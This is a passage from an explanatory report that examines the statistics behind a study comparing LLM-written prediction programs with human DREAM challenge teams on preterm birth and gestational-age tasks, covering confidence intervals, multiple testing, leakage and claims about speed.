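Here m and n are the numbers of cases and non-cases, and S₁² and S₀² are the variances of their numbers.

In the earlier AUROC example, two preterm women had risk scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and three term women had scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The preterm women's numbers are 1 and 2/3, and the term women's are 1/2, 1 and 1. Both groups average 5/6, or 0.83, which is the AUROC. The variances are about 0.056 and 0.083, so the variance of the AUROC is 0.056 / 2 + 0.083 / 3, or about 0.056, and the standard error is the square root of that, 0.24. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUROC and is capped at 1, so it runs from 0.37 to 1. Because the interval includes values below 0.5, the AUROC expected from guessing, a result of 0.83 from five women doesn't rule out a model that does worse than guessing.

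To compare two models on the same women, the DeLong test divides the difference between their AUROCs by its standard error:

z = (A₁ − A₂) / √(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)

A₁ and A₂ are the AUROCs, V₁ and V₂ are their variances, and C is their covariance. C is large when the same women are easy or hard for both models to rank, and subtracting it has the same effect as pairing in the t-test.

### How little the preterm results establish

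Sarwal and colleagues show their intervals as bars on a chart. The ranges below are this report's approximations, calculated from the published scores and the original test sets of 368 blood samples, 384 placentas and 148 women.

| Task | Best LLM, approximate 95% interval | Top team, approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Blood gene-expression (Q1) | 5.0 to 5.8 weeks | 4.2 to 4.8 weeks |
| Placental methylation (Q2) | 1.04 to 1.20 weeks | 1.15 to 1.33 weeks |
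| Preterm birth (Q3A) | 0.48 to 0.66 | 0.59 to 0.77 |
| Early preterm birth (Q3B) | 0.42 to 0.76 | 0.82 to 1.00 |

The RMSE intervals assume that errors follow a bell curve, and the interval for blood does not account for the repeated samples. The AUROC intervals use Hanley and McNeil's formula, a common approximation that requires only the AUROC and the numbers of cases and non-cases. If the researchers used the corrected test set, which excludes the 12 women who were also in the training data, the AUROC intervals should be slightly wider.

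Both LLM intervals for the vaginal bacteria tasks include 0.5, the score for guessing. Random risk scores for the 148 women would reach an AUROC of 0.57 or better on the preterm birth task about 7% of the time, and 0.59 or better on the early preterm birth task about 14% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence that the LLMs' programs had learned anything useful about the bacteria, but they don't rule it out, since the preterm interval extends to 0.66, close to the top team's score.

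Researchers would need a larger test set, of about 550 women with the same mix of preterm and term births, to have an 80% chance of telling a true AUROC of 0.57 from guessing. Golob and colleagues, who assembled the existing test set, list its small size among the limitations of their own study.

The 13 cases of early preterm birth account for about nine-tenths of the uncertainty in the LLM's score, so adding hundreds of women who delivered later would barely narrow the interval. If the program moved one of the 13 from the bottom of the risk ranking to the top, its AUROC would rise by 1/13, or about 0.08, which is nearly as much as its 0.09 lead over guessing.

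The top team's advantage on this task is clear despite the small numbers. The p value of 0.008 implies a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.57 for its lead of 0.33. If the winning score was instead the 0.87 that Golob and colleagues reported, the lead would be smaller and, with the same standard error, the p value would be about 0.02.

### A p value of 0.08 does not mean a tie

On the preterm birth task, the top team's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the best LLM's (p = 0.08). A high p value can mean that two models are about equally good or that the test set is too small to tell them apart, so this result doesn't show that the LLM did as well as the top team.

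The confidence interval for the difference helps distinguish these cases. A human lead of 0.11 with a p value of 0.08 implies a standard error of about 0.063, so the 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.23. Most of that range favours the humans, but it extends from a very slight LLM lead to a human lead larger than the top team's advantage over guessing.

If the top team's true lead were exactly 0.11, a test with this standard error would detect it (p < 0.05) only about 42% of the time.

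To show that two models perform equally well, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, say 0.05, and check whether the whole interval lies within that margin. This interval extends well beyond it.

### "Matches or exceeds" the median team

According to the paper's abstract, the best LLM-written models match or exceed the median team on all four tasks. The published numbers support a literal reading of this claim on only two tasks.

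- **Placental task:** The LLM's RMSE of 1.12 weeks is less than half the median team's 2.5, a gap far too large to be chance.
- **Early preterm birth task:** The LLM is ahead by 0.01, which means nothing with 13 cases.
- **Blood task:** The LLM's 5.42 weeks is slightly worse than the median team's 5.4 as printed. The median has only one decimal, so it could be anywhere from 5.35 to 5.45, and the LLM could be on either side of it.
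- **Preterm birth task:** The LLM's 0.57 is below the median team's 0.58, and rounding cannot reverse the order.

The shortfall on the preterm birth task is tiny, equivalent to ranking about 53 more of the 5,280 pairs wrongly. "Matches" is fair if it means the scores are too close to tell apart. The body of the paper uses a better phrase, "comparable to or better than" the median, for all three tasks except the placental one. Matching the median means more on the blood task than on the preterm birth task, where the median team was barely better than guessing.

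Sarwal and colleagues made a much stronger claim in the abstract of the July 2025 preprint, writing that the top LLM "matched or exceeded top-performing teams" from the challenges. The published results contradict this on the blood and early preterm birth tasks, where the top teams were significantly better. The final abstract uses the median team as the general standard and claims a win over the top team on only one task.

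Gadye's statement that four of the AI tools matched the DREAM teams is closer to what the preprint reports. Gemini, one of the four, completed only the two vaginal bacteria tasks, so the only evidence that it matched human performance is scores close to guessing.

Even the corrected claim compares the best LLM with the median human team. The median LLM would be a more natural comparison, but it had no score on the two dating tasks because five of the eight LLMs failed in both languages. Four of the eight failed on the vaginal bacteria tasks. The human median has a similar but hidden bias, because it leaves out anyone who joined a challenge and never submitted a working model.

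### The ridge regression that beat the top team

The LLMs' one win came from the ridge regressions that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote in Python for the placental task. Ridge regression was a conventional choice. *The association of prenatal ambient air pollution with placental epigenetic gestational age* describes the estimate from Lee's established placental clock as a weighted average of methylation at 558 sites. The ridge regressions also summed weighted methylation values, but used all of the roughly 360,000 sites.

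Using so many sites cancels out much of the noise in each. If 100 sites each gave an estimate of age with an independent error of about 10 weeks, their average would be off by about 1 week (10 / √100). Real sites share some of their errors, so the gain is smaller.

Sarwal and colleagues attribute the low error to efficient software for models with very many measurements. Efficient software explains how the programs could finish in a few hours, when the top three human teams needed dozens of hours to fit their models, but not why the predictions were better.

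One possible reason is that a mistaken correction in the winning team's three-stage model, described in *rplec*, could make a good first estimate worse. Spreading the weight over all the sites may also have helped the ridge models predict more accurately on test placentas from a laboratory not represented in the training data. Both explanations are guesses. Testing them would require adding the corrections to the ridge model, or removing them from the winning team's model, and scoring the results on the same placentas.

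Two LLMs from different companies reached the same 1.12 weeks, but this agreement may be less reassuring than it seems. According to the paper's text, they used different versions of ridge regression, while a figure caption reports that the two programs made identical predictions. Both could be true, for example if one program fixed the penalty strength at a value that the other selected by cross-validation.

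Because the two programs made identical predictions, they made identical errors on all 384 placentas. If the test set happened to suit one program, it suited the other equally, so the second score is not further evidence on whether the win was luck. The agreement does make it less likely that choosing ridge regression was a fluke of one reply, since two LLMs made the same choice independently.

### Choosing the best program after the test

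The researchers identified the "top LLM" for each task from the test scores. This favours the LLMs, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

Six programs completed the placental task, but two made identical predictions, so there were at most five different sets of predictions. If the five RMSEs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.04 weeks (about the uncertainty in a single score), the best program would look about 0.05 weeks better than it really was. Correcting for this would raise its RMSE from 1.12 to about 1.17 weeks, still below the top team's 1.24. The true correction is probably smaller, because all the programs were tested on the same placentas and much of the chance error in their scores was shared.

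The organisers chose the top human team in the same way, by its test-set score, so that score is probably slightly inflated too. Comparing the best LLM with the best team is therefore fairer than comparing it with the median team, where selection raises only the LLM's score.

A researcher with new samples of unknown age could not choose a program by its test score and would have to compare the programs on held-back training data. Choosing by rank could easily have missed the program that beat the top team, since the top-ranked LLM, o3-mini-high, apparently did not.

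### Four tests without a correction

The researchers ran one significance test for each of the four tasks, using a threshold of 0.05. When there is no real difference, such a test gives a false positive 5% of the time. Across four independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for multiple tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0125. The top teams' wins on the blood task (p < 0.001) and the early preterm birth task (p = 0.008) remain significant, but the LLM's win on the placental task (p = 0.02) does not.

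Holm's method gives the same protection against false alarms and is less strict. It sorts the p values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each success:

| Task | p value | Holm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood gene-expression (Q1) | < 0.001 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Pass |
| Early preterm birth (Q3B) | 0.008 | 0.05 / 3 = 0.0167 | Pass |
| Placental methylation (Q2) | 0.02 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Pass |
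| Preterm birth (Q3A) | 0.08 | 0.05 / 1 = 0.05 | Fail |

The LLM's win passes this time, but only because the early preterm birth result passed before it. If the top team's AUROC on that task had been 0.87 instead of 0.92, the p value there would have risen to about 0.02. The smaller of the two p values would then have been second in the list, where the threshold is 0.0167, and both results would have failed.

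Neither method accounts for the best program having been selected, which weakens the evidence slightly more. It is therefore uncertain whether the ridge regression was truly more accurate than the winning team's model. It was almost certainly much more accurate than the median team's model, and its error was at most slightly larger than the winner's. A tie with the winning team would still be a strong result for a program of about a page, written in a couple of minutes.

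## What differed between the human and AI sides

The human teams and the LLMs used data from the same studies but worked under different conditions. Most of the differences favoured the humans. The LLMs had two possible advantages. They came later, when some of the earlier solutions were public, and their programs could read the test outcomes.

| Condition | Human teams | LLMs | Side favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
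| Information on vaginal bacteria | Several samples per woman, age, race, week of sampling, many bacterial tables | One time point and one type of bacterial data | Humans |
| Information on placentas | Methylation, plus public clinical records that the top team used | Methylation only | Top human team |
| Attempts | Up to five in the blood and vaginal bacteria challenges | One per task and language for each LLM | Humans |
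| Feedback | Leaderboard scores | None | Humans |
| Test outcomes | Hidden | Read by the programs to calculate their scores | LLMs, if a program misused them |
| Published solutions to the same challenge | None | Available for the blood and vaginal bacteria tasks | LLMs |

### Less information about vaginal bacteria

The human teams had 3,578 training samples, nearly three per woman. Sarwal and colleagues reduced the data to a single time point. If they kept one sample from each of the 1,268 women, the LLMs' programs had about a third as many samples to learn from. The programs also had only the relative amounts of bacteria, without the diversity measures or the women's age and race.

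Losing the age data probably did not matter much, because the training studies had recorded age for only 46% of the women, according to Golob and colleagues. The studies had recorded race, an important input in the winning early preterm model, for 95%.

Sarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the simplified data may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage, but explain that they needed to keep the task reasonably simple. The simplification probably helped the LLMs write programs that ran, because a table with one row per woman is easier to work with. The tasks with these tables were the only ones that all four successful LLMs completed in R. But the simplification probably also hurt the predictions, because it left the programs with less information to base them on.

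It is hard to say how much the missing information reduced accuracy. If a model has an AUROC of 0.65 with one sample per woman, averaging its scores over three samples whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would shrink the noise by about 18% and raise the AUROC to about 0.68. Removing the week of sampling made little difference to the human models for early preterm birth, and one of them did well with a single bacterial table.

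No single missing input seems likely to explain why the best LLM scored 0.59 on early preterm birth and the top team scored 0.92, though several together might explain more of the gap. The median team had all the extra information and scored only 0.58, so having the information was not enough for a high score. One could test this directly by running the winning team's random forest, which takes only a few lines of code, on the simplified table that the LLMs' programs used.

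### Clinical records for the placentas

The winning team in the placental challenge trained one of its model's three stages with clinical information that the organisers had not supplied. Sarwal and colleagues note that this information was public for the training placentas, so any other team could have looked for it.

The researchers did not ask the LLMs to use clinical information or tell them that it existed. Even with a hint, an LLM limited to one reply would have struggled to find the records of many separate studies and match them to the right placentas without opening a file.

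This difference should have helped the top team, yet the LLMs' ridge regressions still had the lower error.

### Attempts and feedback

In the blood challenge, teams averaged nearly four submissions. After each submission, the leaderboard showed the team its error on the same samples that decided the final ranking. Teams in the vaginal bacteria challenge also had several attempts and a live leaderboard. Sarwal and colleagues list this feedback among the humans' advantages and note that they judged each LLM on a single trial.

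A team that gets feedback can learn which of its ideas work, and this kind of improvement should carry over to new patients. The team can also score better by luck, because it keeps the best of several results.

Luck from submitting several models can't explain the top team's lead on the blood task. The winning RMSE has a standard error of about 0.17 weeks, or about 0.25 weeks after roughly adjusting for repeated samples from the same women. If a team submitted five equally good models whose scores varied independently, the best would look about 0.3 weeks too accurate. The top team beat the best LLM by 0.92 weeks, so it would still lead by about 0.6 weeks after subtracting that amount.

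The top human team was also the best of 37 ranked teams, while only three LLMs completed the blood task. If skill followed the same bell curve on both sides, the best of 37 would be about 2.1 standard deviations above average and the best of three only about 0.8. The researchers also picked the best LLM after seeing the test scores, but on this task that kind of selection helped the humans more.

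Neither side had any feedback from the test set on the placental task, as Sarwal and colleagues write, but the human teams had a leaderboard based on 100 other placentas. They could also run their code and improve it before submitting. The leaderboard may not have helped much, since its placentas had different batch effects from those in the final test.

### Test outcomes and leakage

Unlike the human teams, the LLMs' programs could read the test outcomes, so whether the test stayed fair depended on how each LLM wrote its code.

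The danger is leakage, which means using information from the test set while building a model. Sarwal and colleagues single out a common form, feature selection bias, which occurs when a researcher chooses the most predictive measurements before splitting the data.

The earlier example shows why the order matters. About ten of its 5,000 coin-toss measurements matched the outcome for all ten women by chance. If a program selects those measurements before setting aside five of the women as a test set, a model using any of them will be right about all five test women. The program will then report a perfect score for data that contain no information.

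If the program instead sets the five women aside first, about 310 measurements match the outcome in the other five (5,000 × 2/32). Each of these predicts a test woman's outcome correctly only half the time, so the test score shows that the model is useless.

The problem remains in a larger dataset if it also has many measurements. With 100 women, half of whom delivered preterm, and 10,000 random measurements, the 20 measurements most closely related to the outcome will have an average correlation with it of about 0.34, ignoring sign, by chance. A risk score that adds up those 20, reversing the negatively correlated ones, would have an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on women who were set aside only after their data had been used to select the measurements.

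Sarwal and colleagues do not describe how they checked that the successful programs were free of leakage. The results give their conclusion some support, because leakage usually inflates scores, and the best LLM-written programs scored close to chance on the two vaginal bacteria tasks and close to the median human team on the blood task.

Only the placental result is good enough to raise suspicion. The ridge regressions there used all of the roughly 360,000 methylation sites, so the outcomes could not have leaked through site selection. A program could still have used the test data improperly, for example by choosing the penalty strength that gave the lowest test error. Readers can check the published code for this.

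The only documented overlap between training and test data is on the human side. In their correction, Golob and colleagues describe the 12 women who appeared in both sets of vaginal bacteria data as a potential source of leakage. A model might have matched a woman's samples across the two sets by her typical mix of bacteria and predicted the outcome recorded for her in the training data.

The 12 women made up 8% of the test set and, if their outcomes were typical, appeared in about 15% of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC for preterm birth. In the most extreme case, where the winning model ranked all of those pairs correctly, its AUROC on the remaining women would be about 0.63 instead of 0.69. The real effect was probably much smaller, because the model is unlikely to have ranked every one of those pairs correctly.

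### What the LLMs could have seen before

The LLMs' training text might have included challenge solutions for the blood and vaginal bacteria tasks, because the results were public before GPT-4o, the earliest of the four successful LLMs, came out in May 2024.

- **Blood task:** Tarca and colleagues published their paper, which describes the winning method, in June 2021.
- **Vaginal bacteria tasks:** Golob and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2023 and made the test data available, along with seven of the nine training studies. Their final paper, from December 2023, links to the code for all the prediction models.

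An LLM could have benefited from prior exposure only through the code it wrote, because it did not make the predictions itself. A page of code is too short to hold a memorised list of hundreds of outcomes. An LLM could have copied a winning method, but the results show little sign of this, as the best LLM-written programs were far behind the winners on the blood and early preterm birth tasks. Prior exposure more likely helped with routine steps, such as downloading the blood data in R, where the LLMs could draw on published examples.

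The dates are more favourable for the placental task, the only one on which an LLM beat the top team. The archive record for the test data, *Placental DNA methylation in normal and complicated pregnancies*, is dated 10 July 2025. The preprint reporting the LLMs' results is dated 7 July, so the LLMs had written their code before the test data became public.

The winning solution was probably not in the LLMs' training data either. The public software package based on it, *rplec*, is dated 27 January 2025, and the team's preprint followed in February. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the two most accurate programs, came out before either, and an LLM's training text normally ends months before its release. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o, so a later version could have been trained on newer text. But the LLMs' ridge regressions do not look like copies, because they had neither the winning model's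 extra stages nor its smaller set of 10,433 sites.

The senior authors knew from running the challenges which approaches had worked, so the prompts could also have included hints from those earlier results. Any such hints would have helped the LLMs, regardless of what was in their training text.

### How much time the LLMs saved

The claims about speed refer to several different periods, which are easy to confuse.

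| Period | LLM study | Human challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one program | A few seconds to two minutes | Not measured |
| Running the placental code | A few hours | Dozens of hours for each of the top three teams |
| Producing the results | About three months | Ten weeks to three months for teams to submit |
| Start to first manuscript | About six months | About eight months (vaginal bacteria) |
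| Start to journal publication | About 13 months | About 17 months (vaginal bacteria), 25 months (blood) |

In the last two rows, the time for the human projects starts when each challenge opened. The 13-month figure is based on the assumption that the researchers submitted their paper around the time of the July 2025 preprint.

Sarwal and colleagues compare the two minutes an LLM needed with the three months allowed for a DREAM challenge. The three months were a deadline, which would be the same for a team that spent two evenings on its entry as for one that worked every day, so the ratio of about 65,000 to 1 doesn't show how much faster the LLM worked.

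Gadye gives a more useful comparison, estimating that experienced programmers would have needed a few hours to a few days to write the same code. If that means three hours to three working days, an LLM that takes two minutes is roughly 90 to 700 times faster. This is still an estimate, because the researchers did not time any programmer on the LLMs' version of the tasks.

The LLMs' speed advantage was much smaller when the time to run the code is included. On the placental task, the LLMs' code took a few hours to run, compared with dozens for the winning team's. Part of this difference comes from the choice of model, since ridge regression is quick to fit and the winning team's model had three stages. The computers may also have differed.

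The biggest contrast in the press release is between the six months the AI project took and the "nearly two years" needed to compile and publish the results of the vaginal bacteria challenge. The six months end when the researchers submitted their paper, while the two years run to publication. The two years also seem too long, since the challenge closed in September 2022 and its paper appeared 15 months later, in December 2023. The figure better fits the blood challenge, whose paper came out 22 months after the deadline.

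A fairer comparison uses the same end point for both projects. Golob and colleagues posted a preprint about eight months after their challenge opened, while the LLM study took about six months from start to submission. The LLM study was still faster, and it covered three challenges instead of one. But Live Science exaggerates when it contrasts the six months with "years" for the same process in the original challenges.

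The human projects also included work that the LLM study did not have to repeat. The organisers of the vaginal bacteria and placental challenges had to produce new test data. The vaginal bacteria organisers also ran the teams' models and analysed which bacteria the best models used. Marina Sirota, one of the study's senior authors, told Live Science that the data started "in good shape", in tables that AI could easily read. She expects generative AI to speed up data cleaning as well, but the study did not test this.

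Writing code was a small part of the LLM project. At two minutes each, the 48 main files would have taken 96 minutes, yet the results took about three months. The rest of the time presumably went into preparing the tasks, running the programs and checking the output. Sirota calls building analysis pipelines "one of the biggest bottlenecks in data science", but faster coding can save only the time people were spending on it. If coding takes two weeks of a 26-week project, making it instant would shorten the project by about 8%.

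The LLMs probably saved more labour than calendar time. Dozens of teams worked on each challenge, while two students did much of the hands-on work in the LLM study. Saving labour matters most to a small laboratory that has data but no programmer.

### When LLMs write the same model

Sarwal and colleagues worry that LLMs trained or prompted in similar ways may settle on a narrow set of methods. They cite the blood task, where all three LLMs that completed it had the same RMSE of 5.4 weeks. Some runs on the other tasks also produced identical predictions, so the 21 completed runs contain at most 15 different sets of predictions.

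In a competition, identical models would lead to ties and give the organisers fewer ideas to learn from. They would also remove one of the main benefits of having many entries, which is that averaging different models can cancel out some of their errors. If m models are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the RMSE of their average is

RMSE of the average = RMSE of one model × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / m)

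If three blood models each had an RMSE of 5.4 weeks and their errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.7, their average would have an RMSE of about 4.8 weeks. If the models are identical, the correlation is 1 and the average is no better than any one of them. The organisers of the vaginal bacteria challenge benefited from differences between models when they combined those of several teams.

Identical models also provide less evidence that a finding is real. Golob and colleagues were more confident that vaginal bacteria can predict preterm birth because several teams had independently built models that performed about equally well. Three LLMs that write the same model count as only one such result, and if the method is poor, all three share its weaknesses.

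Sarwal and colleagues also present standardised code as an advantage of LLMs, because it reduces the inconsistency between hand-written analyses. Standardisation helps when a laboratory wants to process every dataset the same way, but it is a drawback when researchers are still looking for the best method.

The convergence may partly result from asking each LLM only once, since o3-mini-high sometimes chose a different type of model in the repeat runs. A user could also ask for several methods and compare them on held-back training data.

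### Comments from outside researchers

Live Science interviewed three researchers who were not involved in the study. Their quoted remarks are about AI in medical research generally, and none addresses the unequal conditions of this comparison.

Ian McCulloh, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argued that people should judge AI against human performance instead of perfection. He described a client who complained that an AI system missed 15% of cases on a task, without realising his own employees missed 25%. The DREAM comparison measures AI against human results, but McCulloh's argument works best when both sides do the same task under the same conditions.

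Ethan Goh, a physician and researcher at Stanford University, said that health care lacks standard benchmarks for AI. New benchmarks are expensive to produce and soon become outdated as commercial models improve. Reusing finished DREAM challenges avoids much of the expense, but a challenge is a less useful test once its data and solutions are public.

Zifeng Wang, who co-wrote the study of 293 biomedical coding tasks described earlier, called for systems whose plans and intermediate steps researchers can inspect. In that study, LLMs that devised their own workflows were right less than 40% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% when the AI wrote a step-by-step plan and a researcher reviewed it before coding began.
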